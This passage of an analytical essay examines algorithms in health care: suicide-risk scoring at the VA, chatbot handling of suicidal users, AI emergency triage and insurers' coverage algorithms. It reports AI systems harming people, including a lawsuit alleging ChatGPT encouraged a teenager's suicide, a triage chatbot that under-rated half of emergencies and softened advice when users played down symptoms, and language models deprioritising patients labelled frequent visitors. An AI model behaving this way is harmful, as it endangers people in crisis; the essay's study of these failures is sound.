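| An offered call | Very little, since the person can decline | A high score compared with other patients | None |
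| Contacting a relative or friend without consent | Privacy | Recent words or actions that suggest serious danger, and an attempt to reach the person first | Some sign that the crisis is affecting their judgment |
| A police welfare check | Privacy, and control over who comes to the door | Specific signs of danger within hours, reviewed by a human | Serious doubt that nobody can settle by phone |
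| An involuntary hold | Liberty | A clinician's finding, after an examination, of immediate danger that nothing milder would control | A finding that the person can't currently understand or weigh the decision |

A score from health records can't meet the last two standards. One reason is that a hold might last three days, so the relevant risk is the risk during those days. At the rate Harris and colleagues found, only about one flagged veteran in 18,000 would die by suicide in any three-day period. Holding someone because of the score alone would fail the usual test for hard paternalism, which requires a strong likelihood of preventing serious harm.

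The score also contains almost no information about capacity. Divorce, for example, may raise a man's risk of suicide, but it doesn't stop him from understanding a decision. A clinician also can't treat the wish to die as sufficient proof of incapacity. If it were, nobody with that wish could count as competent, and the distinction between soft and hard paternalism would disappear in the cases where it matters most.

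The best defence of a brief hold is Mill's example of the man at the damaged bridge. A suicidal crisis often passes, death is irreversible, and a short delay allows time to find out whether the person is thinking clearly. When there is real evidence of immediate danger, this can justify a hold of hours or days, but not weeks. It doesn't apply if the clinician has already talked with the person and found them competent.

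Under the VA's clinical guideline, as GAO describes it, care depends on what the person says and does. People who intend to die and can't keep themselves safe without help are typically hospitalized. Those who have suicidal thoughts but can stay safe usually get intensive outpatient care. REACH VET only leads to questions about these things. But the same guideline covers every step from the flag to a secure ward, so a voluntary call can lead to less voluntary care. The veteran's answers are far better evidence than the score, so a veteran who fears being detained may not answer honestly.

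### When someone tells a chatbot

People who would not tell a doctor about suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot. The chatbot company has the user's own words at the time, which REACH VET lacks, but nobody at the company can examine the user, who may be a novelist or someone worried about a friend.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but was not reporting self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis helplines instead. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him.

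ChatGPT still shows helplines. In the United States this is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text, and OpenAI tells users they can contact a crisis line even if they aren't in immediate danger. The company has also added ways to involve people the user knows. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can be alerted to signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, who can name one other adult in advance, provided that person accepts the role. If the monitoring software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason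 and suggests checking in, without quoting the chat.

Other companies face similar demands. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes a California law that requires chatbots to remind minors that they aren't talking to a human and to direct those with suicidal thoughts to emergency services.

Trusted Contact involves someone else while largely respecting autonomy, because the user agreed to it while well, much as with an advance directive. But it protects only those who sign up, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name. Users can also remove the contact at any time, presumably even soon after the warning.

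The alerts to parents are easier to justify as protection for someone whose judgment is still developing, but they could make things worse for a teenager who is in despair because of violence at home, or because her parents would reject her for being gay. Somebody would need to check for such causes before sending an alert.

Here as well, most alarms would be false because few people are in immediate danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a million users are in immediate danger, and that the software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 8% would be correct. If each alarm sent a message to a friend, most of the false ones would lead only to an awkward phone call. If each alarm sent the police, officers would visit the homes of about 1,000 people who were in no immediate danger. Human reviewers should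 be able to remove many of the false alarms, but they can judge only from the text.

### Whether people would stop confiding

The case for intervening is strongest when the person has told only the chatbot that they are suicidal. If they write that they are about to attempt suicide, and the company knows where they are, privacy does not seem a good enough reason to give up the chance to keep them alive. A promise never to call emergency services would be too strict. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a policy mainly about violence, now says that in some sensitive cases the company may contact others who are well placed to help.

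The argument against offering unrequested help is that people who expect intervention will stop talking. D'Hotman and Loh (2020), in *AI enabled suicide prediction tools*, write that many people at risk already avoid their doctors because they fear stigma and forced treatment. According to Nextgov/FCW, the VA considered asking every patient a sensitive question about safety at home but decided that this might worry them. It planned instead to have software search clinicians' notes for things patients had already mentioned. Searching the notes spares patients the question but also takes away their chance to refuse to answer, and a patient who found out about the search might say less next time.

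A policy of calling the police could prevent fewer deaths than showing a helpline if it deters people from confiding in a chatbot. Suppose that, for every 1,000 people who confide, showing a helpline prevents two deaths and calling the police would prevent three. If the police policy led 40% of them to stop confiding, only 600 would remain, and the policy would prevent 1.8 deaths instead of the helpline's two. It would prevent more deaths than the helpline only if it drove away less than a third of them. The real numbers could be very different, but nobody can set such a policy well without some idea of them.

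The calculation also assumes that confiding in a chatbot does people some good. If the parents in the lawsuit are right about what happened to their son, it can instead harm them, and losing some of those conversations would do no harm. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in its own tests when the model could draw on short safety summaries of earlier conversations. That makes the conversations more worth having, but the software then keeps a record of a user's distress, which some users would want to know before typing anything.

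## Emergency triage: who is seen first

In a crowded emergency department, seeing one patient sooner makes another wait longer. By contrast, when the VA calls a veteran who turns out to be fine, other patients lose very little. Emergency doctors eventually treat nearly everyone, which they can't do when a hospital runs short of ventilators, but some conditions get much worse in an hour.

### How a nurse sorts the queue

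A nurse gives each patient an urgency level within minutes of arrival, with little information, and the level shapes the rest of the visit, as ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) explains. The most common American scale, the Emergency Severity Index, has five levels. Level 1 is for people who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for those who are at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of tests and treatments they will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

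The lower levels therefore measure workload as well as sickness, and the order of treatment doesn't strictly follow need. Hospitals often send level 4 and 5 patients to a separate fast-track area, while level 3 patients typically wait longer, so someone with a sprained ankle may be home before a woman with stomach pain has seen a doctor.

Suppose six patients are waiting for one doctor, who needs 15 minutes for each. Moving the last patient, Nora, to the front cuts her wait by 75 minutes and adds 15 minutes to each of the other five waits, so the total waiting time stays the same. The move does good only if a minute's delay harms Nora more than it harms the average person she passes. But if she needs only five minutes of the doctor's time, the move still cuts her wait by 75 minutes and adds only 25 minutes to the others' combined wait, which is the argument for a fast track for patients who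 can be treated quickly.

Nurses often choose the wrong triage level. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments that compared each patient's level with the care they turned out to need. Nurses had placed 28.9% of patients too high ("over-triage") and 3.3%, or about 176,000 people, too low ("under-triage"). Of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention, nurses had initially identified only about two-thirds as the sickest. They also placed Black patients too low about 19% more often than white patients.

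Basu argues that sorting patients is legitimate only to the extent that it reflects need. That seems right for the top two levels, but applied strictly, it would rule out the fast track, which helps people who aren't very sick and does little harm to those who are.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

In 2025 Taylor and colleagues published an evaluation of an AI triage tool, TriageGO, in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes how the tool works and how it affected patient flow and revenue. The software uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chances of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. It recommends triage level 1 or 2 if the chance of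 critical illness or emergency surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may choose a different level.

Pain is not one of the three outcomes the software predicts, so a patient with a kidney stone can be in agony and still have a low chance of each. The ordinary scale lets a nurse choose level 2 for severe pain, so this patient may depend on a nurse willing to disagree with the software.

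The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The evaluation compared the 180 days before and after each introduction, about 175,000 visits in all.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The largest visible change was that nurses judged many more people well enough for the fast track. The number of patients in the top two levels hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period, though the tool may have caught some emergencies that a tired nurse had overlooked.

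The median time patients spent in the department fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjustment for other differences, the evaluation attributes 15.6 of those minutes to the tool, a cut of 5%. Levin also credits the tool with making room for 9.6% more visits, but in Levin's own economic model, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients, so something else probably explains much of the increase. The first department started using the tool in May 2021, when many Americans were returning to hospitals they had avoided earlier in the pandemic, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate that from the tool's effect.

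Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin estimates that the departments kept $12.6 million of this as extra margin if most of their costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Levin and one co-author are entitled to royalties from the technology, as is Johns Hopkins University, which developed it. The company that funded the economic analysis owns the firm that sells the tool.

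Shorter visits are good for patients, but they don't show that nurses assigned the right levels. A hospital could also shorten visits by mistakenly sending seriously ill patients to the fast track. This matters beyond Yale because other hospitals are adopting similar tools. UMass Memorial Health, for example, is extending one called KATE AI from a two-site pilot to the rest of its emergency departments, according to TechTarget.

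### Missed illnesses and false alarms

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Only four, all on adults, gave comparable figures for how well AI predicted critical illness or deterioration. Their combined AUC (area under the curve) was 0.874, which means that when one patient who became critically ill and one who didn't were picked at random, the models gave the first a higher score about 87% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AUC was between 0.065 and 0.120 higher with AI.

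That is a real improvement in ranking, but the AUC alone doesn't determine how many sick people a hospital will miss, because that also depends on the hospital's threshold. The studies differed so much that the review's predicted AUC for a new setting ranges from about 0.80 to 0.92.

In a model of 10,000 visits, Ashour and El-Banna projected that AI triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Nobody has observed these effects in a hospital. The projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the threshold is set, and the review recommends prospective studies at several hospitals before routine use.

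The projection implies between about one and ten extra false alarms for each critical illness caught, depending on which ends of the two ranges are combined. By the formula for a screening threshold, even ten would be acceptable to anyone who thinks missing a critical illness is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, as most people would.

However, a false alarm in an emergency department makes other patients wait longer, while the patient moved ahead of them gets faster care (and perhaps some unnecessary tests). In breast screening, the harm falls mainly on the woman who goes back for tests she didn't need. If each of 120 false alarms pushed five people back by 15 minutes, they would add 150 hours of waiting in total. Averaged over 10,000 visits, that is less than a minute each. Nurses in the audit that Basu describes already gave nearly 2,900 of every 10,000 patients too high a priority,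 so another 120 would add little. The trade looks good on these numbers, although it would be worse at busy times. TechTarget cites a study in which peak crowding raised the risk of death by more than 5%.

The average also doesn't show who waits. A critically ill patient whom the software misses waits in the middle of the queue, where every false alarm delays her further. If the software misses one group more often than another, as nurses did in the audit, that group is harmed by both the misses and the false alarms.

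A hospital may then have to choose between overall safety and fairness between groups. Imagine that nurses alone miss 40 critical illnesses a year, 20 in each of two equally large groups. With tool X they would miss 4 in the first group and 16 in the second. With tool Y they would miss 12 in each. Either tool is safer for both groups than no tool. Nurses would miss four fewer illnesses in total with X than with Y, but four-fifths of the remaining misses would be in the second group. A hospital that looks only at the total will choose X without noticing that it has also made a decision about fairness between the groups.

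### A label in the record

TriageGO works from a fixed list of inputs, but an LLM can read whatever staff have written about a patient. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested how this affects the order of treatment, using records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source models which patient should go first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), all three models chose the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance when the records contained no demographic, social or potentially stigmatising details.

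The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse, and asked again. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results, and the effects varied a lot between models, but the frequent-visitor label did harm in every model and at both hospitals. At the VA, recent emergency visits and a diagnosis of depression can make a veteran more likely to get a phone call, but similar facts could lower the same veteran's priority in emergency triage.

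Wording seemed to matter too. A stigmatising description disadvantaged the patient more than a neutral one in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the published examples differ in content as well as tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a different medical state from heroin use that day, and "17 visits in the past 12 months" is more specific than "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". Part of the gap may therefore come from the information rather than the stigma.

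The results are also hard to interpret because the researchers added the details to patients they knew would deteriorate, so any loss of priority counted as harm. If frequent visitors are less likely than other patients to be in danger on a particular visit, a model that used the label could be more accurate on average. A hospital would still have a good reason to leave the label out. As Alexander notes, staff often take these patients less seriously already, and a model that has learned the same bias could apply it at every visit, including one when the patient is having a heart attack. Psychiatric history is harder to leave out because it can matter for treatment, but a nurse can know about it without the model using it to rank patients.

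Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm in this experiment. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), however, reports that nine language models sometimes changed a patient's priority because of social or demographic background alone, when given 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. Both findings could be right, because a model can change its answers without consistently harming one group, and the two teams tested different models.

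Jarrett concludes that hospitals should test each tool against what happened to real patients before using it. This is sensible, though his experiment compared only pairs of patients, and a nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room.

### Asking a chatbot whether to go

Before seeing a nurse, many people now ask a chatbot whether their symptoms need attention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants received scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group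 used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 44.2% and below 34.5%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and named relevant conditions more often. In a summary of the study, Bean and colleagues say people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That slightly overstates the result for deciding where to seek care, because the groups did not differ significantly on that decision.

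Much of the problem lay in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models date from 2024. Current ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking questions, but they still can't take account of a symptom, such as a stiff neck, that the user hasn't mentioned.

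A test from early 2026 by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, examined a newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, varying factors such as the patient's race and access to care. They compared the 960 answers with the judgment of three doctors. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and more care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

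Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. In one asthma case, though, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Suicide crisis line alerts also appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. The mistakes in non-urgent cases were milder. In an example from Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the tool advised someone with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

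A tool that drifts towards "see a doctor in a day or two" will underrate emergencies and overrate non-urgent cases, because errors at either end of the urgency scale can only move towards the middle. Making the tool more cautious across the board would reduce the number of underrated emergencies but increase the number of overrated non-urgent cases. To reduce both, OpenAI would have to make it better at telling the cases apart.

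OpenAI objected that the tool is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message. According to Digital Health Insights, the researchers replied that their scenarios were clear and complete, and that real patients would give worse information. Follow-up questions could well help when information is missing, but in the asthma case the warning signs were already in the tool's answer. The test covered one version of the tool, and OpenAI may since have fixed some of these faults.

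### Too many at the hospital, or too many at home

For one person with an uncertain symptom, an unnecessary visit usually seems much better than an untreated emergency. Developers also have a reason to prefer caution, since they are less likely to be sued over an unnecessary appointment. Bean and colleagues expect that companies may make their chatbots risk-averse and warn that this could overwhelm health services, although they found no significant sign of it in their study.

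The downside of cautious advice depends on how many people follow it. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot about new symptoms, and 20 of them need emergency care. A cautious version sends 19 of the 20 to hospital, along with 200 people who don't need to go. A more relaxed version sends 15 of the 20 and 50 others. The cautious version therefore catches four more emergencies but adds 150 unnecessary visits. If the local emergency department normally sees 1,000 patients a week, those visits increase its load by 15%, three times the extra room that a 5% shorter stay would create. Other patients then wait longer, including some who are seriously ill.

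Catching four emergencies is probably still worth 150 visits, but the town has other options between the emergency department and resting at home. A chatbot can suggest a nurse line, a pharmacist or a same-day appointment, and tell people which changes mean they should go to hospital. Suggesting these options is dangerous only when the chatbot does it for everything, as it nearly did for the patient with asthma.

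A triage nurse can't let patients choose their own urgency level, because the people behind them would wait longer. At home, a competent adult decides whether to seek care, and may decide against it for reasons a doctor would not share, such as cost or fear of hospitals. A chatbot can make a mistake if it tries to respect that person by going along with her own view of her symptoms. In the Mount Sinai test, the odds of less urgent advice rose nearly twelvefold when a scenario played the symptoms down, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. If the tool would otherwise have given such advice 10% of the time, it would then give it about 57% of the time.

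Someone who says "it's probably just my asthma" is guessing about a medical fact. She hasn't decided to accept the risk of respiratory failure, because she doesn't know about it. She is like Mill's man who is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and a blunt warning gives her the chance to decide. The chatbot should put the danger in the first sentence, say why it is urgent and tell her to get emergency help now.

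If she understands this and still wants to stay at home, the chatbot shouldn't exaggerate the risk to frighten her into going. It can tell her which signs mean she is getting worse, and urge her to have someone with her who will call an ambulance if she becomes confused, since she may soon be unable to decide for herself. The person with the sore throat needs to know only that most sore throats get better at home and which few signs would change the advice. She can then decide whether to book an appointment for reassurance.

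## Payers' algorithms: who gets extra care and whose coverage ends

Patients who see a doctor may still need an insurer to pay for what the doctor recommends. Insurers, public programmes and health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, estimate how long care should last and check requests for treatment. They have a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, because they spend money that many people have paid in, but some also keep part of what they don't spend.

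### Predicting cost instead of sickness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to pick the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

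At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because it was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care over the coming year. The developers reasonably assumed that sicker people's care would cost more.

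Two invented patients show how this goes wrong. Denise, who is Black, and Paul, who is White, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Paul sees his specialists regularly, and his care costs $14,000 a year. Denise goes less often because she can't easily get time off work and doesn't much trust the hospital, so her care costs $12,200. The algorithm uses last year's claims to predict both patients' costs accurately, and Paul's are again higher. If the cut-off for help is $13,000 in predicted costs, only Paul gets a nurse.

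The cost gap between Denise and Paul is about the size of the real one. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of their care came late. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust and discrimination by doctors, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

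Doctors could have corrected for errors in the scores, since they helped decide whether to enroll anyone scoring above the 55th percentile, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm could know in advance. The figure is a good measure of how unequal the scores were, but a hospital that changed what its algorithm predicts should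 expect a smaller improvement.

### What each target treats as fair

To find out how much smaller, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. They looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The table shows how much of all patients' costs and illness each group accounted for, and how many of its members were Black.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
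|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each target implies a different view of which patients have an equal claim to help. If the target is total cost, patients who will cost the same have an equal claim. On that view the original algorithm treated Black and White patients fairly, because those in the top 5% of scores went on to have similar average costs, $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If the target is chronic conditions, equally sick patients have an equal claim, which is the rule of need that favoured Ana in the intensive care example. Avoidable cost comes closest to a rule of benefit, because these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital.

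None of the three targets directly measures how much a patient would benefit from extra care. A nurse may not be able to help the sickest patients, or they may already be getting plenty of help, as many of the veterans flagged for suicide risk were. A count of chronic conditions also includes only diagnosed ones, so it probably still understates the needs of people like Denise who rarely see a doctor.

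The table makes it hard for a payer to defend training a model on total cost on the ground that savings help everyone in the plan. The model trained on chronic conditions captured nearly as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, and the model trained on avoidable cost captured more and selected more Black patients. Much of the extra spending that the total-cost model found was spending a nurse was less likely to prevent.

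The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to build the change into later versions, but their study tested it only on existing data and can't show whether it reached patients.

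In 2020 Congress requested a federal review of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A review limited to tools that use race as an input would miss this algorithm, which did not use race. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The maker's national test partly addresses that concern, though other companies' tools could still be better or worse.

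### From an average stay to a last day

The length of past patients' stays can be just as poor a stand-in for need. Most Americans over 65 have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. They can get it directly from the government or through a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a set payment for each member. Some need weeks of rehabilitation after leaving hospital, and naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company since renamed Home & Community Care, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that it compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. (Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry.)

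Suppose Rosa is recovering from a broken hip, and the five earlier patients most like her stayed 10, 12, 14, 18 and 31 days. The average, 17 days, is a sensible forecast for a manager planning beds. But if an insurer had stopped paying at 17 days, two of the five would have lost coverage before they left, one of them two weeks before.

Cutting the long stays without lengthening the short ones would also make the average inaccurate, lowering it to 14 days. If the developers added these shortened stays to the database, 14 days would become the estimate for the next patient like Rosa, even though nobody had recovered faster.

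Staff targets can turn an estimate into a limit even without a written rule. Potter cites internal documents showing that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 17-day projection, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, an employee with ten patients like Rosa would have 1.7 days to spare for all ten. One patient who needed 31 days would exceed the projection by 14 days, about eight times that allowance, so the employee could meet the target only if other patients left earlier than projected.

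Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in 2023. The complaint accuses the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" (quoted in the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*).

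UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Even if that is true, the families could still have a strong complaint, because a director can sign every denial and hardly ever depart from the estimate, much as doctors at one Mongolian hospital followed Watson's advice nearly every time. It would be more informative to know how often directors approved stays well beyond the projection, and what happened to the staff who asked for them.

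### Nine appeals in ten

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go unchecked. If all of those were right, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if all were wrong, it would be 99.98%, so appeals alone are almost no help in estimating the overall rate. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But many patients in rehabilitation are old, ill or confused, and may go home or pay the bill without learning that they could have won. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because doctors often send better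 records with an appeal.

The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more useful because more people appealed. Private plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about one in ten of all denials, and some of the unchallenged denials may also have been wrong. These figures cover all kinds of care, so they aren't evidence about nH Predict in particular.

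A better test would be to have independent doctors review a few hundred randomly chosen denials, including ones nobody appealed, without knowing the original decision. That would remove the selection problem at little cost to a company of UnitedHealth's size.

### What the court can decide

The lawsuit may not produce such a test. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) reports that Judge John Tunheim dismissed four counts in February 2025, including negligence and insurance bad faith. Federal Medicare law overrides most of the state-law claims. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts.

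In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, Chipman and Graham (2026) explain that the case now depends on plan documents that told members clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court could therefore find that UnitedHealth broke this promise without deciding whether 19 days was enough for Lokken, or that it kept the promise even if the estimates were poor.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In the latest ruling, on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint to add a "filed-rate" defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). This defence is roughly that courts shouldn't second-guess prices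 accepted by a regulator. It matters because the families argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. The families had objected to the amendment in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) because the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until September 2026 to disclose expert evidence for treating the case as a class action, and the magistrate judge later extended that deadline to 14 October. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict wrongly ended anyone's coverage.

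### Medicare's pilot with private reviewers

Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before the plan will cover a service. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, almost never required it. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

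CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, justifies the WISeR pilot with an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of health spending. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, said the pilot would protect patients from "unnecessary and often costly procedures". Waste is a real problem, and *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (Yaver, 2026) harshly criticizes WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying doctors for each service encourages them to order too many.

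Six private contractors, mostly technology companies, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that these contractors earn a percentage of the savings, which CMS calculates from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. Medicare's ordinary regional contractors receive only the cost of their reviews. CMS has added safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, the contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

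According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes that these rules encourage contractors to get decisions right the first time and give them no incentive to deny requests. This seems too optimistic. Suppose a contractor earns $50 for each denial that stands and wrongly denies 100 requests. If patients appeal 12 of these denials, matching the 12% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, and win every time, the contractor loses $600 and keeps $4,400. The penalty works only when patients appeal. Quality reviews could catch the other wrongful denials, but only if CMS also checks denials that nobody has challenged. Paying contractors a flat fee for each request they review would remove the incentive to deny.

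The pilot started badly. In February 2026 CMS found that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned the pattern of denials in Washington, where some letters were blank or incomplete. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Contractors in New Jersey and Arizona blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

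*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites doctors and patients who described Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot as "horrendous". According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue for documents that include reports of harm to patients. These complaints show that serious failures happened but not how common they were, because doctors whose requests went through smoothly had no reason to complain.

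The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes how researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. Use of steroid injections fell 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, which is good evidence that prior authorisation caused the drop. For injections, the effect shrank from 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, perhaps because contractors became faster or doctors learned what to write.

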